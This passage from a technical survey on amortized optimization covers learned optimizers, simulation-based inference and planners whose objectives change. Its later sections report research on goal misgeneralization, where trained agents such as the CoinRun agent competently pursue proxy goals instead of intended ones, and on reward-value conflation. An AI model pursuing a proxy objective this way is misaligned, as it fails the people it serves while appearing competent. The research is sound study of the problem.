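for every value of the parameters θ. If the ratio varies with θ when the network's answer replaces p(θ | x), the answer is wrong. Training can penalize this variation on any dataset, even one whose true parameters nobody knows. With 32 extra datasets centred at 3, the network became almost exact at distances well beyond 3, and four extra datasets already gave a clear improvement. The architecture was the same in both versions. The collapse therefore came from what the simulations had left undetermined, and a bigger network would not necessarily have prevented it.

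The gains were less uniform on real data. The group modelled annual air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States between 2004 and 2019. They again used 1,024 simulations, with the MCMC program Stan as the reference. The table gives the average absolute error in the posterior mean for two of the five parameters, according to how many countries' real data the extra signal used.

| Parameter | None | 4 countries | 8 countries | All 15 |
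|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the previous year | 0.153 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Noise level (logarithm) | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.148 | 0.002 |

The ordinary network's error on the first parameter was about three quarters of the prior's standard deviation of 0.2. Real data from four countries removed most of this error. For the noise level, the error nearly disappeared only when every country in the test had also been in training. This suggests that the broad transfer in the bell-curve example may be partly due to that example's simplicity.

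An advantage in simulation can also disappear outside it. In *Neural Posterior Estimation for Spatial Individual-Level Epidemic Models*, Mao and Deardon (2026) trained two networks on simulated epidemics. One received only the daily number of new infections, while the other also received the location of each infection. In simulation, the network with locations had lower errors and narrower intervals for the spatial parameters, and its results were closer to those from MCMC.

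They then applied both networks to the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak in the United Kingdom, with data on 1,177 farms and MCMC as the reference. Both recovered the reproduction number, the average number of farms that one infected farm infects. But for the rate at which transmission declines with distance, the network with locations gave a narrower distribution that was shifted away from the reference. One plausible reason is that the simulator treats all infected farms as equally infectious, so that transmission depends only on distance. When a network uses more of the data, more of the differences between real and simulated outbreaks can affect its output, and its training did not prepare it for them.

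### Larger datasets than in training

Some shifts do much less damage. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) tests a network on problems with more dimensions or more data points than it trained on. The network's distance from the reference posterior was 0.031 with extra dimensions, 0.027 with extra data, and 0.040 with both. The distances for a standard MCMC method on the same problems were 0.012, 0.0025, and 0.0052. The network was about 3 to 11 times as far from the reference, but it took at most a tenth of a second per problem, while MCMC took 95 to 308 seconds.

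Extra data can also increase the gap when the network's absolute error stays the same. A posterior normally narrows as observations accumulate, with a width proportional to 1/√n for n observations. Sun, Fang and Nicholls (2026), in *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling*, explain that a fixed error in its centre then becomes larger relative to its width. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart, the KL divergence is 1/2. If the network's error is this large at n = 20, the same offset gives a divergence of 5/2 at n = 100, because the variance is five times smaller. In the notation of the bound, β has grown fivefold, so the same error carries a larger penalty in the objective.

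Sun and colleagues trained networks on datasets of 5 to 20 observations and tested them on up to 100. A network that is only given the number of observations, n, as an extra input must learn how the posterior narrows from examples in that small range. They instead started from a standard estimate of the centre, such as the sample mean, and trained the network to learn a correction that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. On six benchmarks, this version matched the reference posteriors more closely than every other amortized method tested, at both 50 and 100 observations. They attribute the gain to the built-in structure rather than to greater network capacity. They also constructed cases where this structure can fail because the usual rate does not hold or the posterior keeps several peaks.

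### Learned optimizers

People normally train a neural network with a hand-designed update rule, such as Adam. A learned optimizer replaces that rule with a small network, which takes the gradients as input and outputs changes to the weights. The context is a whole training problem (a network and its data), the solution is a set of trained weights, and the objective is the training loss. Amos classes these systems as semi-amortized because they use the gradient of the objective at every step, but this access doesn't protect them from distribution shift.

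A one-dimensional example shows how a learned rule can fail on unfamiliar problems. Let the objective be ½hy², where the context h is the curvature, and suppose the learned rule is gradient descent with a fixed step size of 1. Each step multiplies y by 1 − h, so if the training problems all have h close to 1, the rule solves them almost immediately. At h = 1.9 the error still shrinks by 10% per step and is close to zero after 100 steps. At h = 2.1 the error grows by 10% per step, reaching 1.6 times its original size after five steps and nearly 14,000 times after 100. The best solution is y = 0 for every h, so it doesn't vary with the context (K = 0), and the failure comes entirely from how sharply the learned rule's output depends on h.

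This risk arises in practice when learned optimizers are applied to larger models or longer runs than they were trained on. A longer run is itself a shift, because late in the run the optimizer's own earlier updates have produced weights and gradients unlike any in its training.

*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) traces the field to Andrychowicz and colleagues, who in 2016 framed optimization as a recurrent process that a network could learn. In the most ambitious attempt, Metz and colleagues (2022) trained VeLO on thousands of tasks, using 4,000 months of computation on Google's TPU chips. VeLO outperformed Adam on a wide range of problems. But *Celo2* reports that it failed to generalize to tasks beyond 600 million parameters, and in that paper's tests on Atari games, VeLO's reward stagnated well below that of AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The VeLO paper had reported similar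 trouble with reinforcement learning.

Later work greatly reduced the training compute. *Celo* (2025) used 24 GPU-hours and reported better results on unseen tasks than both hand-designed and earlier learned optimizers. It learned both the update rule and a step-size schedule. Moudgil and colleagues, who developed its successor, Celo2, say that Celo doesn't generalize to large-scale tasks because it also learned the schedule.

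Celo2 therefore learns much less. The program rescales the network's output to a standard size, and the user chooses the step size. In the one-dimensional example, the network then chooses only whether to move y up or down. If it chooses correctly, y approaches zero at a constant speed and then stays within one step of it, whatever the curvature, so the runaway growth cannot occur.

Training Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images, in runs of at most 2,000 steps. Moudgil and colleagues then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times the size of the training tasks, and it remained stable and competitive with a well-tuned AdamW. On an image classifier, it ran for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest training run, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps. VeLO had already been trained on that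 dataset and that type of network. On the Atari games, Celo2 roughly matched AdamW.

The comparison with VeLO is not entirely even, because Celo2 was given the best of seven step sizes for each new problem, while VeLO tuned itself. Celo2 also uses a hand-designed processing step from another optimizer, Muon. When the researchers matched Celo2 and Muon in everything except the update that enters that step, the final losses on a medium-sized language model were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. So there is stronger evidence that the learned rule still works at large scale than that learning it was worthwhile.

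On a small language model, rescaling the output lowered the loss from 3.961 to 3.812. Applying the same rescaling only after training gave a loss of 3.992, so the network had to be trained with it. The researchers also randomly rescaled the weights of the practice networks during training, which exposed the optimizer to a wider variety of gradients. This change mattered more, since the loss was 4.417 without it.

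Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that learned optimizers often can't compete with hand-designed ones because they are trained mostly on short runs. Their method shifts computation toward the longer runs on which the optimizer fails, and adds guidance from an expert optimizer. They report substantially better results on long runs and unfamiliar tasks, including language models and image classifiers.

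Short training runs don't always have this effect, though. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports success on held-out language tasks over 100,000 steps with an optimizer trained on runs of only 160 steps. The same optimizer beat Adam on an image classifier larger than the models it was trained on. It wasn't used for the weights at each network's input and output, so it too covered only part of the problem.

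All these comparisons use another optimizer as the reference, since nobody knows the best possible weights for a language model. The true gaps of these optimizers are therefore unknown.

### What training performance can forecast

A good result on training contexts is compatible with almost any result elsewhere. For example, a map that returns x² up to x = 1 and stays at 1 afterwards has a training gap of zero. At x = 2 its gap is 9, nearly twice that of the straight line, even though the line was worse on every measure available during training.

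Training performance is most informative about new contexts when they are close to the training contexts and small changes in context have small effects. The loss then grows gradually, and tests at a few increasing distances can show the trend. The network that handled extra dimensions and extra data may be an example, though two or three sizes beyond the training range are too few to establish a trend.

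Sudden breakdown is harder to anticipate. The learned step size still works at h = 1.9, and a five-step test at h = 2.1 shows only slight deterioration, so anyone who intends to use a learned optimizer on long runs has to test it on long runs. Recording speed as well as success would give some warning, because the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy rises sharply as h approaches 2.

A network's apparent confidence can be misleading. Mishra and colleagues' network gave its narrowest distributions where it was most wrong, so a user who trusted it only when its distributions were narrow would have relied on its worst answers. BayesFlow offers a separate check, which compares the network's internal summary of a new dataset with its summaries of the simulated ones and flags unusual cases. This check measures how unfamiliar a problem is, which doesn't show how much worse the answer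 will be. Celo2 worked on problems a million times larger than its training tasks, while a road map with one closed bridge may look ordinary even if the closure makes the planned route unusable.

Building known structure into a network can make its performance on training contexts a better guide to its performance on new ones. If the designer of the straight-line example knows that the solution grows with the square of x, the network only has to learn c in ŷ(x) = cx². Training gives c = 1, and the gap is zero at every x. Similarly, Sun and colleagues built in the rate at which posteriors narrow, and Moudgil and colleagues fixed the size of the update. In each case, people supplied the rule for extrapolating and the network learned the rest. If the rule is wrong for the new contexts, a small training gap is again a poor guide to the gap there.

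Without such knowledge, the safest way to forecast the gap is to run the reference solver on a small random sample of the new contexts. But a small sample can miss rare catastrophic failures. If the map fails badly on one context in a hundred, a sample of 50 will include no such failures about 60% of the time.

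## Planners with one objective trained into the weights

When the courier firm starts judging routes by fuel use instead of travel time, its fully amortized network keeps returning the same routes, because neither the context x nor the weights have changed. The routes can change only if someone trains the network further or x changes.

The score does change. Let f be the objective used in training and f′ the new one, with best solutions y* and y′*. Leaving out x for brevity, the regret under f′ is f′(ŷ) − f′(y′*). Adding and subtracting f′(y*) splits it into two parts:

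regret under f′ = [f′(ŷ) − f′(y*)] + [f′(y*) − f′(y′*)].

The first bracket, the deviation, is how much the new score changes because the map's output differs from the old optimum. The second, the mismatch, is the old optimum's regret under the new score. Even a map with no amortization gap would have this mismatch, so training the map more thoroughly on f can't reduce it.

The deviation can be negative, unlike the mismatch. Suppose the network's route takes 62 minutes and burns 5.0 litres of fuel, the fastest route takes 57 minutes and burns 5.6 litres, and the most economical route burns 4.2 litres. The network's regret in fuel is 0.8 litres, the sum of a mismatch of 1.4 and a deviation of −0.6. The deviation is negative because the network's slower route happens to burn less fuel than the fastest one. If more training led the network to find the fastest route, its regret in fuel would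 rise to 1.4 litres.

### When the objectives are close

The old gap is still informative if the objective has changed only slightly. Suppose f and f′ differ by at most ε for every solution available in this context. Then the map's solution satisfies

f′(ŷ) ≤ f(ŷ) + ε.

The best solution for f′ can't be much cheaper than the old optimum, because y* has the lowest cost under f:

f′(y′*) ≥ f(y′*) − ε ≥ f(y*) − ε.

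Subtracting the second line from the first gives

regret under f′ ≤ f(ŷ) − f(y*) + 2ε = old gap + 2ε.

For example, suppose some routes now carry a toll, which the firm counts as up to three extra minutes. With ε = 3 and the old gap of five minutes, the regret is at most 11 minutes. Subtracting 1.5 minutes from every route's new cost leaves the regret unchanged, but the two objectives then differ by at most 1.5 minutes, so the bound falls to eight minutes. In general, the difference between the largest and smallest values of f′ − f can replace 2ε in the bound.

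The bound weakens when rewards accumulate over time. Many planners use a discount γ, a number below one that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If two reward functions differ by at most δ at every step, the total reward of any fixed policy changes by at most

δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ),

which takes the place of ε. This is 10δ for a discount of 0.9 and 1,000δ for a discount of 0.999, so a small difference at each step can leave room for a large regret.

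*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) uses the same δ to analyze how the best policy for one task performs on another. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes each task by a list of weights. Its bound on the loss in a new task includes a term proportional to the distance between that task's weights and those of the nearest solved task. These results can guarantee a small loss only when the new task is close to an old one.

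### When the objectives conflict

The best straight line for the objective (y − x²)² was x − 1/6, and its gap at x = 1 was 1/36. Suppose the target changes from x² to −x², so that

f′(y; x) = (y + x²)².

At x = 1 the best solution is now −1, where the new objective is zero. The line still returns 5/6, so its regret is (11/6)², or about 3.36. A perfect map for the old objective returns 1 and has a regret of 4, so it does worse on the new objective despite having a smaller gap on the old one. The mismatch is 4 for both maps, and the line's deviation of −0.64 accounts for the difference in regret.

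The perfect map does better than the line at some points. At x = 0.5, the line's error points away from the new target, and its regret is 0.34, against 0.25 for the perfect map. Averaged over the interval, though, the line has the lower regret, 0.783 against 0.8. The old gap alone doesn't determine which map will have the higher regret, because it doesn't include the direction of the error.

With a complete reversal, f′ = −f, the relation is exact. If the costs have a highest and a lowest value, then

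regret under −f = (highest f − lowest f) − old gap.

Each reduction in the old gap then increases the new regret by the same amount. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if a planner's reward model is systematically biased, a more accurate world model can make the planner more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

### What a value function stores

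A planner may store values instead of solutions. For example, suppose a robot moves one cell at a time along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The episode ends when the robot enters either end cell. Entering cell 4 earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best total reward is 1 from cell 3, 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.81 from cell 1, and a fully trained value network stores these numbers. In cell 2, the predicted total is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for moving right and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for moving left, so the planner moves right.

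Now move the reward to cell 0 without changing anything the planner observes.

| Starting cell | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Best total under the new reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Total the planner earns | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From cell 2, the planner still walks right and earns nothing, although it could have earned 0.9. Its amortization gap under the old reward is zero in every cell, so all of its regret comes from the mismatch between the old and new rewards.

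The stored 0.9 for cell 2 combines the location of the reward, the distance to it and the assumption that the robot walks straight there. No part of the number represents the reward alone, so a programmer who moves the reward from cell 4 to cell 0 has to recompute the values. Search would help only if it used the new reward. The best total from cell 2 happens to be 0.9 under both rewards, but the best move reverses, so checking that value alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

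Treating values as rewards causes a different failure. Suppose a designer rewards the robot with the stored value of each cell it enters, and with 1 for entering cell 4. Starting from cell 2, walking straight to cell 4 gives a return of 1.9. Walking back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever gives about 9.5, so the robot never reaches cell 4.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) calls this reward-value conflation and finds it in earlier experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The learned function rewarded positions that were only likely to lead to the true reward, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

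### Competent pursuit or general breakdown

The corridor planner scores zero under the new reward but is still an excellent planner for the old one. A planner whose camera had failed might also score zero. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can score the same behaviour on the new problems under both objectives. The score on the old objective stays close to a reference solver's if the planner is still competent, and falls if it has broken down.

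Comparing the planner with random actions gives further evidence of whether it is broken or competent. Under the new objective, a broken planner should score about the same as random actions, but a competent one can score much lower if the objectives conflict, because it reliably reaches outcomes that the new objective penalizes. The test is harder to interpret when the problems also change, as in the chess variant Horde, because unfamiliar contexts can themselves break the planner.

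Experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, provide such tests. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on modified versions of simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the 100,000 generated training levels, but was at a random accessible location in the test levels.

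The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally went past the coin without collecting it. They scored well on progress to the right but badly on coins. Unlike the corridor planner's input, their input showed the change, because the coin was visible in the image.

Since an agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident, the coin score needs a baseline. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and made the coin invisible in some tests. The agent's reward was nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it had been reaching visible coins by chance. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, and their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than the baseline predicted, so the coin may have had a slight influence. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another replication, in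 which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. According to the paper, better avoidance of hazards could explain the difference.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three other tasks:

- In one maze, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.
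- In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, in 102 trials that excluded cases where the line blocked the way.
- In a task with keys and chests, only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

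The last case shows that a learned goal can be a means to the intended one. Collecting keys was a good strategy while keys were scarce, but it wasted time once they were plentiful.

Shah and colleagues produced both a breakdown and competent pursuit of the wrong goal in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that varied between episodes, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each incorrect one. In training, an expert bot sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always chose wrong spheres, the agent crossed the terrain skilfully, followed the bot, and scored far below a random policy.

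This agent also observed its past rewards, so its input contained evidence that following the bot was a mistake. It had never needed to respond to that evidence during training, because the bot had always been right.

Scoring by both objectives requires guessing the old objective. Langosco and colleagues propose a more general test, which compares how probable a path is under a mixture of goal-seeking agents and under a mixture of simple fixed rules. They tried it in a grid where each possible goal was one square. For paths that led to the goal's former location, the probability of a goal-seeking agent was 0.9999. For paths that imitated a breakdown, it was 0.07. They scripted the paths themselves, so this validates the test on clear cases but is not evidence about trained networks. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

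Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires goal-directed behaviour and low reward on the intended objective. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, they formalize goal-directedness but not what counts as low reward. Regret under the intended objective measures the shortfall, but someone still has to choose a threshold. Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would enable it to do the task well. Without this condition, a planner might count as pursuing the wrong goal when it could not have achieved the right one.

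These experiments show that a trained system can competently pursue the wrong objective. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to produce this behavior, so the experiments don't measure how often it happens.

### Objectives that training cannot tell apart

The reward in CoinRun was always for getting the coin. One might therefore object that the agent had no old objective of reaching the right-hand end, and that the researchers attributed one to it afterwards. During training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" favoured the same behaviour, so the data did not distinguish between them.

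The objection is correct about the training data, and it affects how the regret divides between the amortization gap and the mismatch. Suppose an agent passes a coin worth 10 points without taking it and reaches the end, for a total regret of 10. If f is the coin objective, f and f′ are the same, so the mismatch is zero and the whole regret is an amortization gap on an unfamiliar context. If f is the objective of reaching the end, the gap is zero and the mismatch is 10.

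A large gap on the coin objective means that the agent will miss the coin, but it doesn't predict where the agent will go. If we instead describe the agent's objective as reaching the end of the level, we can predict where it will go, and researchers can test that prediction on new levels. An objective attributed to a fully amortized planner is best treated as a testable hypothesis about its behavior. The objective may not have been written down during training, and the network may not represent it separately.

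Langosco and colleagues tested whether their agent was going to the wall at the end of each level or simply moving right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. That description fits the ordinary test levels, but an agent seeking that location would have stopped at the wall.

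The same agents also had a value function, which shared an image-processing network with the policy and evaluated it during training. In 950 images, the value function's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with permeable walls, its estimate peaked just before the wall, but the policy kept moving the agent right. The policy and the value function generalized differently despite training together on the same rewards, so there may be no single objective that describes both, even within one agent.

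Shah and colleagues give a small example in which the ambiguity can be calculated. An assistant learns a traveller's preferences from two past choices. Each time, she took a non-stop night flight and rejected two flights with a stop. Her true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. Weights of +1, −5 and +2 explain both choices equally well, although they favour expensive night flights. Suppose she then chooses between a non-stop day flight costing 4 and a non-stop night flight costing 9. The true weights give scores of −4 and −12, so she would take the day flight. The mistaken weights give 4 and 11, so the assistant books the night flight, with a regret of 8.

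The assistant's error is easy to find because its objective is three readable numbers, but an amortized planner's weights contain no such list. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for the general condition in which two goals produce indistinguishable behaviour in training but not outside it. The paper shows that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralization.

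Training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal even when a few training levels distinguish that goal from the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1 and only 1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, or proxy. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other 99%, so its average loss is at most 0.01, and training that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best can accept it. If every level in deployment distinguishes the goals and the policy loses more than half the possible reward on each, its average loss exceeds 0.5. The paper's theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that a particular network will learn the proxy.

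To see what networks do learn, they trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the mazes where the cheese was usually in a corner, and in those with keys and chests, ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour until this share reached about 10%. In the third kind, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough. Below these thresholds, the agents scored well by the proxy on the distinguishing levels but failed at the intended goal, as expected if they were competently pursuing the proxy. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. The share needed therefore depends on the task, so a percentage that works for one can't be assumed safe for another.

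Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that repeatedly select the levels on which the agent's regret is highest. If an agent ignores the cheese, the levels where this matters come up more often. The strongest version worked at every positive share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. It estimated regret by using a solver to find the best achievable reward in each maze, then subtracting the current agent's average reward there. A version that estimated the best achievable reward from past attempts did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, because agents had rarely achieved high reward on the distinguishing levels. When no training level distinguished the goals, selection helped only if the method could create such levels by editing others.

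If several objectives fit the training data, the network's architecture and training history influence which one describes its later behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on only one object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then a second. Each training maze contained a single object, so training put no constraint on which object an agent would choose when there were two. Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

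The choices were nevertheless largely consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for each object, separately for each agent. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This is strong evidence against general breakdown, at least in mazes so similar to the training mazes. It also complicates the idea that an agent pursues one fixed target, because the agents behaved as if they valued several colours and shapes to different degrees, including some that had not been part of their goals.

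Shape usually mattered more than colour in Brown and Young's experiments, but the agent in Langosco and colleagues' second maze usually followed colour. Both groups trained convolutional networks with PPO, so knowing the network type and training algorithm isn't enough to predict which feature a new agent will follow. Brown and Young used one architecture and a single random seed per agent, so their ranking of features may not generalize.

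Retraining did not erase earlier goals. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each colour and shape has a value and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the sum reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, all values start at zero, the required sum is 1, and both features learn at the same rate. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. If the second goal is a red ring, its value starts at 0.5 because red already has that value. Training then adds 0.25 to both red and ring, raising them to 0.75 and 0.25. The red ring is worth 1, but the red cross is worth 1.25. The agent would therefore still prefer the old goal, even though it had learned to reach the new one when that was the only object in the maze.

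The full model also allows for agents learning features at different rates and confusing them with one another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that left out the order of training did almost as well, so the order explains only a small part of the variation. A version that used only the latest goal did worse. For a planner with its objective in the weights, good performance after retraining doesn't show that the new objective has replaced the old one.

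Similar traces of training can appear in systems that receive their goal in words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model in a grid where it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, and the model succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the now useless key still systematically influenced the model's behaviour. The researchers conjecture that associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, compete with the goal stated in the prompt.

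## Planners that receive the objective as an input

When the courier firm's dispatcher enters a weight for fuel along with the addresses, the context becomes the pair (x, w), where w is the weight, and the amortized map is ŷ(x, w). If the firm starts to care more about fuel, the dispatcher raises w. The regret on the new problem is then

f(ŷ(x, w); x, w) − f(y*(x, w); x, w),

which is the ordinary amortization gap at a new context. As long as the input can express what the firm wants, there is no separate mismatch between an old objective and a new one.

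In the straight-line example, suppose the objective is f(y; x, w) = (y − wx²)², so that w = 1 gives the original target x² and w = −1 gives the reversed target −x². The best straight line for each w is w(x − 1/6). At x = 1 and w = −1, a map that has learned this rule has a gap of 1/36, compared with a regret of 3.36 for the line that did not take w as an input.

Whether a map learns the rule depends on the weights it trains on. If they all lie between 0 and 1, w(x − 1/6) and |w|(x − 1/6) fit the training data equally well. But at w = −1 and x = 1, the map with |w| still returns 5/6, so its gap is 3.36. If every training weight is 1, the map's output need not depend on w at all. The bot-following agent in Shah and colleagues' experiment may have ignored its past rewards for the same reason.

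Some new objectives only recombine familiar parts. The dispatcher might enter a weight of 0.35 when training included 0.3 and 0.4, or pair a familiar weight with a new kind of address list. Others, like w = −1 above, lie beyond the training range. The dispatcher can't enter some objectives at all. If the firm wants fewer left turns but the form only has a field for fuel, the network returns whatever route suits the fuel weight. In the straight-line example, no value of w gives the target x³. The closest setting is w = 5/6, and even a map with no amortization gap would then have an average regret of 1/252. This regret again comes from a mismatch, here between the objective someone wants and the nearest one that the input can express.

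### Universal value functions

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained networks to predict V(x, g), the best total reward from state x when the goal is g. In most of their experiments the goal is itself a state, and entering it earns a reward of 1. For the five-cell corridor, a perfect network would return 0.81 for cell 1 and 1 for cell 3 when the goal is cell 4, and the reverse when the goal is cell 0. A planner in cell 2 that moves to the neighbour with the higher value would therefore change direction as soon as g changes from cell 4 to cell 0.

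The researchers' preferred design has two networks, one that condenses the state into a short list of numbers and one that does the same for the goal. The predicted value is the dot product of the two lists (multiply matching entries and add the results). The researchers arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, found short lists for the rows and columns that approximately reproduced the table, and trained the networks to output those lists. This method was about ten times faster than ordinary regression. It also lets the planner handle a state and goal that did not appear together in training, because other entries in the same row and column constrain the missing one. As the researchers removed more of the table, the planner's performance declined gradually.

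Goals that are absent from the whole table are harder. Schaul and colleagues trained a network on a random half of the possible goals in a one-room grid, and it reached a useful level on the other half. In a four-room maze, they trained on goals in three rooms and tested on goals in the fourth, where the network scored 24% on a scale from 0% for random actions to 100% for optimal behaviour. Transfer to the fourth room depended on two favourable conditions: the network had already encountered that room's cells as states, and it represented states and goals with the same features. In another grid, a trained network needed about 1,000 further samples to perform well on new goals, while one starting from scratch needed about 100,000.

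A more structured description of the goal can help a planner generalize to much larger problems. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) studies puzzles whose states and goals are lists of relations, such as "block 1 is on block 2". The network passes messages between objects that share a relation, so the same weights apply to any number of objects. During training, a search algorithm guided by the network's value estimates solves practice problems, and the solutions improve the estimates. After training on Blocksworld problems with fewer than 30 blocks, the network solved problems with 488 blocks without search.

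A problem counts as solved here if the plan reaches the goal, whereas the amortization gap would be the number of moves the plan takes beyond the shortest one. Even at familiar sizes, the training loop never solved all of its practice problems in Floortile, another of the planning domains. Each domain also has a fixed vocabulary of relations and a fixed set of actions, so a goal can specify a new arrangement of blocks but not a property outside that vocabulary.

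The form of the goal also limits the tasks that universal value functions can handle. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, note that a planner trained to reach single states can't be told to reach the nearest of several states, or to reach one while avoiding others. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about dense rewards, which are given in many states and can't be represented by a single goal state.

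### Successor features

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* replaces the goal state with a list of weights. It assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features,

r(x, u, x′) = φ(x, u, x′)·w,

where φ is a list of measurable quantities and w holds one weight for each. On a courier's route, φ might contain the minutes and litres used on each leg. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be the features at successive steps after taking action u in state x and then following policy π. With E for the expected value,

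Q(x, u) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …]

= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w

= ψ(x, u)·w.

The weights move outside the brackets because they are the same at every step. ψ lists the successor features, the discounted totals of each feature that the policy will collect. A network can learn ψ by the usual methods for value functions, with features in place of rewards. A new objective is then a new w, and a single dot product with ψ gives the old policy's value under that objective.

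That value is still the old policy's value. In the corridor, let the two features record entering cell 0 and entering cell 4, and let the policy be "always go right". From cell 2, ψ is (0, 0.9) after a step right and (0, 0.729) after a step left. With w = (0, 1), the values are 0.9 and 0.729, as in the previous section. When the reward moves to cell 0, w becomes (1, 0) and both values become zero. These values are correct, because a robot that always goes right after its first step gets no reward, but the planner can't use two equal values to choose left.

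The paper addresses this by storing several policies, each with its own ψ. Under generalized policy improvement, the planner scores each action by the highest value that any stored policy assigns to it, then takes the action with the highest score. If the stored policies also include "always go left", a step left from cell 2 has a value of 0.9 under the new weights, and the robot goes left.

The combined policy can outperform every policy in the library. Suppose a third feature records entering cell 2, and only that feature earns a reward. Starting from cell 2, both stored policies walk to an end of the corridor and earn nothing. But a step left followed by "always go right" re-enters cell 2, which is worth 0.9. After stepping left, the planner compares its options again, steps back into cell 2, and repeats the cycle. It earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7, the most any policy could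 earn from there.

For a new task with weights w and stored policies that are optimal for weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the paper proves that

Q*(x, u) − Q(x, u) ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × (φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε).

The left side is the value of the best policy for the new task minus the value of the combined policy. On the right, φ_max is the largest norm of the feature vector at any step, and min_j ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance from the new task's weights to those of the nearest solved task. The term ε is the largest error in the estimated values of the stored policies on the new task. As before, the factor 1/(1 − γ) accounts for losses that accumulate over many steps.

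The distance term follows from the earlier bound for a fixed plan, which says that the plan's gap grows by at most 2Md when the context moves a distance d. Here the context is w, and the value of any fixed policy changes by at most M = φ_max/(1 − γ) per unit of distance. The nearest stored policy therefore has a gap of at most 2Md on the new task. Generalized policy improvement does at least as well as that policy, except for a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ) from errors in the estimates.

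The guarantee is weak unless the tasks are very close. In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and exact values, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2 apart, so the bound is about 28, although no policy can earn more than 1. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the library would need a solved task whose weights are within 0.005 of the new ones. The calculation leaves out the planner's gain from combining policies, which can be large.

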